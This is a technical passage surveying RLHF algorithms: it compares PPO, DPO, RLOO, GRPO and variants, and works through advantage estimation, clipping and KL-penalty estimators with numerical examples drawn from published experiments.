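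Lambert was unconvinced that summer because he had heard rumours that the PPO baseline was weak and doubted that the result would carry over to larger models and more general tasks. Xu and colleagues show how easily a weak baseline could mislead. Before RL, their 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems in five attempts. Basic PPO training reduced this to 18.0%, but rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

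The programming reward came from test cases, so it was verifiable. On a dialogue task with a learned reward, the same three changes made little difference, raising PPO's average score from an independent reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718. Both scores were above DPO's 0.611, so PPO's lead in dialogue did not depend on the changes. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

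Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO. In each round, the policy writes new completions, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%. On a safety dataset, ordinary DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO then raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model, and its answers were considerably more helpful than those from iterative DPO.

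The results on code were more extreme. On a set of competition problems, the model solved 15.2% before RL and 22.4% after PPO. The model trained with ordinary DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code. That zero looks like the result of a collapsed training run, and the training pairs were labelled by test results, so it is weak evidence about learning from human preferences. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, PPO slightly reduced the share of introductory problems solved, from 30.0% to 29.4%.

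Ivison and colleagues ran the broader comparison, which is the source of Lambert's figures on data and algorithms. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. They tested the results on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, against 56.8 for the starting model, so some datasets made the model worse. They then trained with both algorithms on five of the datasets, giving each algorithm the same comparisons and cutting the larger datasets to about 61,000 examples.

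| Preference data | Source of the data | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | AI models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | AI models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average and at most 1.2. Changing the dataset moved the average score by up to 6.3 points under either algorithm. PPO did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. All the PPO runs used learned rewards, although the best dataset contained AI judgements. A small team with a fixed budget would have gained more from better comparisons than from switching to PPO.

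### Why sampling can help without adding information

Online training's advantage is hard to explain in theory. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and passing data through another model cannot add information. The policy's new completions add no human judgement either, because the reward model labels them. Swamy and colleagues investigated why online training still performs better.

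In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both online and offline training so that a difference in optimiser could not explain the results. The offline version learned from human comparisons. For the online version, they started from the same checkpoint and trained a reward model on the same comparisons. They then sampled 25 completions for each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as they varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

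Several explanations did poorly in further tests. Nearly tripling the online training set with new prompts made almost no difference, although more samples should have helped if they made optimisation easier. Better regularisation could not be the full explanation, because both versions used the same regulariser. An online round still helped when all the training completions came from a single model, which counts against the idea that reward models simply make better use of varied data.

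Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging text is easier than generating it, much as checking a completed Sudoku grid is easier than filling one in. A reward model only has to recognise a good finished summary, whereas a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that could follow, so the rewards implied by its token probabilities are harder to learn. With a limited number of comparisons, training can therefore produce a more accurate reward model than policy. Online training then searches for a policy that scores well under that reward model, and so skips many policies that fit the comparisons but do not correspond to any simple standard of quality.

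Two of their results support this. A reward model that scored whole completions predicted held-out preferences better than one built from token probabilities, when both used the same data and the same underlying network. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

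They then looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. One was writing two-word summaries, which requires almost no planning, and an online round improved the win rate by about one point at most. Another rewarded summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. To judge summaries this way, a model has to predict roughly what the human wrote, and a model that can do that could simply output its prediction as the summary. Online training didn't improve results on this task, but another pass of offline DPO improved them slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

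These are good tests because their results could easily have contradicted the explanation. But they used small models on one kind of task, mostly with GPT-4o as judge, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. They expect online training to have a larger advantage in long conversations and tasks that require planning, but did not test this. Their results also don't show that developers need PPO, since the online version used DPO's loss throughout.

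### Newer evidence and current practice

Training can be online to varying degrees. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a semi-online form of DPO in which the copy of the model that generates completions receives the latest weights every *s* updates. Setting *s* to 1 makes training fully online. With larger values, the completions come from older weights, which brings training closer to the offline version.

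Zhang (2026) reported controlled experiments on why iterative DPO beats offline DPO in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. The results suggest that the separate preference model is a key factor. Zhang proposes training such a model first, then training the policy offline on its estimates. If the preference model gives A a 73% chance of beating B, the policy can learn from that probability instead of from a label that records only that A won. Zhang agrees with Swamy and colleagues that a separate judge is valuable, but the work suggests that developers may be able to get much of the benefit without sampling from the current policy.

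A narrower experiment from the same month shows that fresh samples can help a model keep to a strict output format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) found that models trained with offline DPO often broke the required format when β was low. Models trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online RL algorithm, followed it every time, even with no KL penalty, because any malformed output immediately received a reward of −1. The format check is a verifiable reward, but the DPO failure is the same as in Xu and colleagues' counterexample, where offline DPO has no direct control over completions missing from its preference pairs.

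The objection to RL therefore holds in a weaker form. Developers can train on preferences without PPO, and good comparisons matter more than the choice between PPO and DPO. But a separate judge seems to help, as do fresh completions when the stored ones no longer resemble the policy's current outputs. RL researchers can contribute to both, even if the final update uses DPO's loss.

Large developers have combined the methods. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that the makers of the most capable models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, almost always trained a reward model and then used it on new completions. Llama 3 is a mixed case, because Meta updated the policy with DPO but did so over several rounds while collecting new comparisons of its recent models' answers.

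Two of the recipes that Lambert treats as standard in his textbook handle preferences differently. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 on preferences with DPO, then used RL for tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek used RL for both preferences and checkable tasks in the final stage of training R1, with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and rule-based checks for reasoning.

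## Estimating which completions to reinforce

When a policy trains on fresh completions, the algorithm determines how strongly to reinforce each one. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all start from the policy gradient formula. Lambert explains that they differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage (how much better a completion did than expected) and in how they keep updates from becoming too large.

### The policy gradient

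Write R(x, y) for the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and θ for the policy's weights. For a prompt x, training tries to raise the average reward, where the sum runs over every possible completion:

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. If R is treated as fixed for the moment, only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

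∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. Sampling cannot estimate it in this form either, because a sample average weights each completion by its probability and the sum does not. A rule from calculus solves the problem. The gradient of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π ∇log π. Putting that into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

This step is called the log-derivative trick. Each term now includes the completion's probability, so the sum is an average over the policy's own completions. Developers can estimate it by sampling a few completions, scoring them and averaging R ∇log π. The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes y more likely, and R sets the size and sign of the change. The formula doesn't use the reward's gradient, so the score can come from a neural network, a unit test or a person.

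### Why subtracting a baseline helps

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between completions A and B with equal probability, and a single weight controls the choice. Raising the weight makes A more likely, so ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the rewards are 11 for A and 10 for B, sampling A gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling B gives 10 × −0.5 = −5. The average is 0.25, which correctly makes A more likely, but each estimate is off by 5.25. Reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient itself would take about 440 samples.

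Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards removes the noise. A sample of A now gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a sample of B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so every sample produces the right answer. Real policies have billions of weights and many possible completions, so no baseline removes all the noise, but one close to the average reward removes much of it.

The baseline does not change the average because the probabilities always add up to one. For any number b that does not depend on the sampled completion,

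Σ π(y | x) b ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇(1) = 0

The same identity justifies treating R as fixed. The KL penalty in R depends on the weights through log π, but the extra gradient from this dependence also averages to zero.

### Four ways to estimate the advantage

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. The name, which Lambert thinks is probably a backronym, stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In modern terms, this is the product of the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and ∇log π. One baseline that is easy to compute is the average of all rewards seen so far in training. But this average doesn't depend on the prompt, so even a mediocre completion has a positive advantage on an easy prompt.

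REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, estimates a separate baseline for each prompt. The policy generates k completions, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the other k − 1. If four completions score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best has an advantage of 2 − (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.33, the two middle ones have 0, and the worst has −1.33. Leaving out a completion's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that completion, as the identity above requires. RLOO therefore needs at least two completions for every prompt.

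PPO instead trains a value network to predict the final reward from a partly written completion. Let V₁ be its prediction before the first token, V₂ its prediction before the second, and so on, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards at each token. Without discounting, generalised advantage estimation (GAE) works from the change in the prediction at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

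The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a three-token completion scores 2 at the end, ignoring the KL penalty, and the network's predictions before the three tokens are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.6. The changes are −0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, with the last measured from the final prediction to the score. With λ at 0, these changes are the advantages, so the first token has a negative advantage only because the prediction fell after it. If the prediction of 0.8 was too low, training may discourage a harmless token. With λ at 1, the advantages are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.4, the final score minus each prediction. The network is then only a baseline, and its mistakes add noise without biasing the result. Lower values of λ reduce the noise but make the advantages depend more on the network's accuracy.

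GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, drops the value network. Like RLOO, it samples a group of completions for each prompt and gives every token in a completion the same advantage. To compute that advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the completion's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

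The four methods give similar estimates for this group, but they differ much more when the rewards are nearly equal, as the last column shows. The table assumes that past rewards average 0.8 and that PPO's value network predicts 1.0 before the first token.

| Estimator | What it subtracts from the reward | Rewards 2, 1, 1, 0 | Rewards 1.01, 1, 1, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Average of past rewards | 1.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.8 | 0.21, 0.2, 0.2, 0.19 |
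| RLOO | Average of the other three | 1.33, 0, 0, −1.33 | 0.013, 0, 0, −0.013 |
| PPO (first token, λ = 1) | Value network's prediction | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 |
| GRPO | Average of all four, then divides by the standard deviation | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

### How GRPO can amplify reward model noise

RLOO's advantages are a hundred times smaller in the second group than in the first, while GRPO's are the same in both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people should prefer the best completion to the worst 88% of the time when their rewards differ by 2, but only 50.5% of the time when they differ by 0.02. A reward model can easily be wrong by 0.01, so GRPO may be reinforcing an error in the second group as strongly as it reinforces a clear preference in the first.

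The division also changes the effect of the KL penalty. RLOO normally includes the penalty in the reward, but Lambert notes that the standard version of GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. GRPO therefore rescales the reward but not the penalty. With the same β, the penalty is in effect 100 times weaker relative to the reward in the nearly tied group than in the other group.

This kind of amplification is mostly a problem for learned rewards. When a check returns only 1 or 0, the completions in a group either all get the same reward, which makes every advantage zero, or include at least one pass and one failure. In the second case, even a small standard deviation reflects a real difference between completions, provided the check works.

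Dividing by the standard deviation has two advantages. It makes the size of an update independent of the reward's units, so developers don't have to retune the learning rate for every new reward. It also keeps training from ignoring prompts whose completions get nearly equal rewards. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* cites theory and experiments in which policy gradients vanish when rewards vary little. But the units of a Bradley–Terry score carry information, which GRPO discards.

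Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would keep more of it. If the two groups in the table made up a batch, the standard deviation of their centred rewards would be about 0.5. The best completion in the first group would have an advantage of 2 and the best in the second 0.02, so the hundredfold difference would remain.

### Taking PPO apart

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF needs PPO's added complexity. PPO came out of work on agents that start with random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin a training run. In their fine-tuned Llama model, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first token, and the top 16 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 had more than 90%. They argued that gradient estimates should therefore be fairly stable, and that earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on text came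 from models with a random or weak starting point.

They removed PPO's parts one at a time, using learned rewards throughout. They first lowered λ, which reduces noise but adds bias, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Reward fell with every reduction, so the lower noise didn't make up for the added bias. They then removed clipping, which limits how far an update can move the policy. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and training went slightly better without it. Removing the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities did no harm either. This left a vanilla policy gradient that still treated each token as an action and used a learned baseline.

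The last step was to treat the whole completion as one action, which removed the need for a value network. The researchers compared the resulting versions of REINFORCE and RLOO with PPO, DPO and RAFT, a method that samples several completions and fine-tunes the policy on the best one. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dialogue data. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' completions against the originals in the datasets.

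| Method | Win rate (%), summaries, Pythia | Win rate (%), dialogue, Pythia | Win rate (%), dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two completions | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four completions | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four completions | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
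| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE did as well as the vanilla policy gradient or slightly better, so ignoring partly written completions did not hurt performance. RLOO with four completions was 6 to 9 points ahead of REINFORCE. Noise therefore still matters in RLHF, and a better baseline is worth using as long as it introduces no bias. Increasing the number of completions from two to four helped much less. It raised RLOO's average win rate from 61.3% to 61.9% and lowered the result for Pythia on dialogue.

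PPO's low scores are harder to interpret. On the dialogue task, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, against about 61 for RLOO with four completions and 104 for DPO. The judge had to choose the more helpful answer, and such short replies will often lose. Clipping and the ratio probably don't explain why PPO finished 20 points behind the vanilla policy gradient, since removing them had barely changed the reward in the earlier test. Poor tuning is at least as likely an explanation. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues, who also used learned rewards, both found PPO ahead of offline DPO, whereas here it was 30 points behind with Llama.

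The comparison between RLOO and RAFT is more convincing because both had the same number of samples. The researchers added random noise to the reward model's scores, and at the higher noise levels RAFT's reward dropped far more than RLOO's. RAFT trains only on the completion with the highest score, so an error that gives the wrong completion the highest score does a lot of damage. RLOO uses every score in proportion to its size, so random errors tend to cancel over many completions. GRPO was not tested, although its division by the standard deviation may also affect its sensitivity to noise. The experiments also did not examine overoptimisation, and the win rates come from the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts.

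### The benchmarks that followed

*Back-to-Basics Revisited*, presented at a 2024 workshop, announced a larger benchmark of sixteen RLHF algorithms, with more extensive searches over their settings. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same two tasks, summarisation and dialogue, mostly with a learned reward model of the same size. For each algorithm, they tried three values of each of three settings. The project took more than 3,500 training runs.

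They compared the best version of each algorithm with the supervised model it started from, and used a larger Gemma model as the judge.

| Method | Win rate (%), summaries | Win rate (%), dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE without baseline | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points. The differences among the top three methods are too small to rank them, especially since the judge was only about 70% accurate. PPO's deficit is larger and appears on both tasks. Two groups using different models have therefore found REINFORCE-style methods ahead of PPO with learned rewards. But the second group tuned only PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature, not λ or the clipping range. The benchmark also did not include RLOO,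 so the evidence that RLOO beats PPO comes from the first group's experiments.

Spangher and colleagues warn against judging algorithms by reward alone, because some methods reached high rewards with outputs that had collapsed into repetition. Their examples of bad behaviour include a "summary" of someone's relationship problem that only repeats the fragment "increa". Most of the best runs used the smallest learning rate tested, which suggests that a small step size mattered for almost every algorithm at this scale.

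### Length and difficulty biases in GRPO

GRPO became the standard choice for RLVR after DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, whose answers grew steadily longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that GRPO itself could cause part of this growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each completion, which divides the completion's advantage by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token in the short answer has a weight of −0.01 and each token in the long one −0.001. Training therefore penalises each token in the short answer more heavily, which shifts probability towards the long one. Among correct answers, training favours the short ones.

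The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has 16 completions and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If eight are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the gap between right and wrong grows from 1 to 2. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the gap grows to 4.1. Very hard and very easy questions therefore count for more than they would if training maximised the average reward.

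Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". The advantage is then the reward minus the group average. For rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, that gives 1, 0, 0 and −1, which are three quarters of RLOO's values. The ratio is the same for every group of four, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. Dr. GRPO is therefore essentially RLOO with PPO-style clipping.

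*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* claims that its method mainly improves efficiency, because wrong answers stop getting longer during training while reasoning performance stays about the same. With the paper's full recipe, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, but the choice of base model and prompt format also contributed to that score.

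Later work on mathematics and similar tasks disagrees about how much the length bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds the same bias in a separate analysis and links the longer outputs to training on wrong answers. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. The direction is as predicted, but the effect is small and the test had only 100 problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests the effect might be small because correct and incorrect samples contribute about equally to a typical GRPO update, so their opposite pressures on length largely balance.

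The starting model may explain some of the disagreement. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that training with GRPO's averaging was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same question varied widely in length. Training was stable on a model of similar size that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning and whose answers varied less in length. This would be expected, because dividing by length has little effect on relative weights when the lengths are similar. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

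The evidence on Dr. GRPO and the length bias comes from training with verifiable rewards, but the bias could also affect RLHF. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, some of them written before GRPO existed. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every training text has the same length and the division is harmless. With a learned reward, the division would weaken the penalty on long completions that score below average. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to long-windedness in preference-trained models, and the effect would be hard to separate from a reward model's bias toward long answers.

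The evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation in RLHF is only indirect. RLOO, which doesn't do this, did well in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues. GRPO, which does, performed about as well as REINFORCE with a baseline in the later benchmark. A direct test would train the same policy with and without the division, using the same learned reward model and a separate measure of quality.

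### Proposals from 2026

Whether the difficulty bias is a fault depends on which questions training should concentrate on. Kaddour (2026) argues in *Target Policy Optimization* that GRPO gives hard questions too little weight, even though it divides by the standard deviation. A policy that rarely answers a question correctly produces few correct samples to reinforce. In a simplified task with one right choice per question, a plain policy gradient gives a question the policy gets right 10% of the time one fifth of the weight of a question it gets right half the time. GRPO gives it one third. A learner that was told the right answers would give both questions equal weight. By that standard, dividing by the standard deviation partly corrects the plain policy gradient's imbalance.

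Target Policy Optimization (TPO) replaces the advantage with a target. It takes the policy's relative probabilities for the sampled completions, p, and their standardised rewards, u, which are the same numbers as GRPO's advantages. It then calculates the probabilities the completions ought to have:

q = p exp(u) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one

This applies the closed-form solution behind DPO to a handful of samples instead of every possible text, and uses the latest policy instead of the reference model. If four completions are equally likely and their rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the targets are 65%, 16%, 16% and 4%. Training moves the policy towards these values, and the gradient is zero once it reaches them. A policy gradient has no target at which it stops, so the size of the change depends on the learning rate and on how many updates the developer makes from the same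 batch.

Kaddour found that TPO's largest gains over GRPO came where success was rare. In a toy task that rewarded a small network only for reproducing a ten-token sequence perfectly, TPO's error rate was 7.4% and GRPO's was 50.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, language models trained with either method ended up at about 85–87%. On a graph-colouring puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B reached a score of about 0.96 with TPO and stayed near zero with GRPO. That failure could partly reflect GRPO's settings, since in another toy task its error was 4.3% with one pass over each batch, 37.6% with two and 6.3% with four.

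All of TPO's tests used checkable rewards, and the language models had fewer than 2 billion parameters. TPO's main strength may matter less in RLHF, where a reward model gives almost every completion a different score, so groups with no signal are rare. Standardising rewards, as TPO does, could also do more harm there. Kaddour acknowledges that the target becomes very sharp if one completion scores 0.001 and the rest score 0. In a group of 16 equally likely completions, the target would give the one that scored 0.001 a probability of about 81%.

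Another 2026 proposal, *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, was tested with a learned reward. It keeps GRPO's advantage but changes which weights the algorithm updates first. The first stage trains only the model's final layer, which turns its internal representation into token probabilities, and the second trains all the weights. The final layer goes first because it was observed to change fastest in ordinary RL. In three runs with Pythia-2.8B, the first stage barely raised the reward, but the first epoch of full training then raised it more than standard GRPO did. The final layer changed most for tokens related to document structure, such as the end-of-text marker and the word "Appendix". The experiment shows faster optimisation but cannot show that people would prefer the answers, because the same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the improvement.

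## Limiting the size of each policy update

Developers limit how far training moves a policy in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both compare the policy with an older copy of itself. They limit each update by comparing the policy with the version that generated the current batch of completions, and they limit the whole run by comparing it with the frozen reference model. Small updates can still add up to a large change. If each of 500 updates makes a certain kind of answer 1% more likely, that answer ends up about 145 times as likely as at the start.

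### Importance ratios and clipping

After the first update on a batch, the completions no longer come from the current policy, as the policy gradient formula requires. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample according to how much more often the new policy would produce it. PPO calculates a weight for each token:

w = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the completion. If π_old gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the updated policy gives it 0.13, the ratio is 1.3.

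Lambert explains that updates can become destructively large when this ratio moves far from 1. PPO therefore clips it. For a token with advantage A, the algorithm maximises

min( w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. When the clipped value is the smaller one, it is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. The table shows four cases with ε at 0.2.

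| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | Makes it less likely |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Makes it more likely |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | None |

A token stops contributing to the gradient only if its probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours. If it has moved the wrong way, the gradient still applies and pushes it back. The ratio can still pass 1.2, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. On the first update from a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

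A 20% limit on increases lets a token with probability 0.5 rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8, which helps to keep the policy's outputs varied. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the upper limit affected both the speed of training and the level at which performance eventually settled. Their rewards came from checking answers to mathematics problems.

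CISPO, which the AI company MiniMax used to train its M1 model, caps each token's weight but keeps its gradient. With a cap of 5, a token with a ratio of 1.3 has a weight of 1.3, and one with a ratio of 10 has a weight of 5. Khatri and colleagues tried caps of 4, 5 and 8 and saw no significant difference, so CISPO needs less tuning than DAPO. Other researchers shrink large ratios gradually, but *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes hard clipping as still common.

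### One ratio per token or one per completion

GRPO uses PPO's token ratios, although it gives every token in a completion the same advantage. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the importance-sampling correction should apply to the whole completion because the reward does. Importance sampling works by averaging over many samples from the old distribution, but training sees only one token at each position. They say the token ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over long answers.

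The exact ratio for a completion is the product of its token ratios, and this product can grow very large. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean instead, which is 1.001 in both cases. It gives every token in a completion this same ratio and clips whole completions.

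GSPO's clipping range looks tiny because it applies to the average probability ratio across a completion's tokens. Zheng and colleagues allowed ratios from 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. With an average ratio of 1.0004, a 1,000-token completion is about 1.5 times as likely as before, and a 10,000-token one is about 55 times as likely. GSPO therefore lets the probability of a long completion change much more than that of a short one.

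The researchers, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested both algorithms on mathematics and code with checkable answers. GSPO reached higher accuracy with the same computing power, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Their model was a mixture of experts, which runs only some of its sub-networks, or "experts", for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts used for the same text were different, which made token ratios change sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers stored the old choice of experts and reused it, a step that GSPO did not need.

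These results are stronger evidence for clipping whole completions than for the argument about importance sampling. GSPO's geometric mean also differs from the correction that importance sampling theory requires. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which a version of GSPO that kept clipping learned at almost the same rate with and without importance weights. Clipping may therefore account for most of GSPO's benefit.

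GSPO was also less reliable when Khatri and colleagues used it. The original clipping range worked poorly, and they needed one about ten times as wide. Several runs then collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for their 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model, and they found no bug that explained the collapses.

*HISPO* (2026) argues that GSPO treats an entire chain of reasoning as one unit, so it cannot distinguish between its parts. Zheng and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection with a variant for multi-turn conversations, which uses a single ratio for the whole completion but gives each token its own advantage.

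### Estimating the distance from the reference model

Limiting the whole run requires an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, because the exact value is a sum over every possible completion. Developers use three estimates that John Schulman described in a blog post. If u is the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, they are

K1 = u, K2 = u² / 2, K3 = e^(−u) − 1 + u

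K1 applies the definition of KL divergence to one sample. It is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the policy gives the sampled text a lower probability than the reference model does. K3 is also correct on average, but it is never negative and usually varies less. K2 is slightly wrong on average but close when the policy and the reference model are similar.

Suppose the policy chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.193. K1 is 0.470 for a sample of A and −0.916 for a sample of B. K3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, K1 and K3 both average 0.193, and K2 averages 0.172.

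A good estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights affects the average estimate by changing both the estimate for each sample and how often each sample appears. A correct gradient must include both effects, but the usual ways of adding the penalty each include only one.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT's developers subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. The algorithm then treats each sample's estimate of the penalty as a fixed number, so training accounts only for changes in how often each sample appears. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates the estimate, so training accounts only for changes in the estimate.

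The table shows the average gradient for each choice in the two-completion example, where a single weight controls the probability of A. The correct value is 0.22. A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimate | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| K2 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| K3 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

K1 in the reward is correct because the part of the gradient it leaves out averages to zero. K1 in the loss contributes only that part, so it applies no penalty and just adds noise. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign here, so the intended penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. K2 is the least accurate estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct in the loss.

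Putting K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but it optimises a different objective. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that, when the model makes a single choice, this minimises the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which changes the best policy. In the example used to derive DPO, the better of two completions should have a probability of 0.88 at a β of 0.5, but the swapped version gives it 0.81. At a β of 0.1, it should have a probability of more than 0.9999 but gets about 0.95.

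In a long completion, a word that switches the answer into another language may incur only a small penalty itself, but it affects every word after it. Tang and Munos point out that a loss that adds up separate penalties for each token leaves out this effect on later tokens. They found such losses in open-source RLHF software, including the libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

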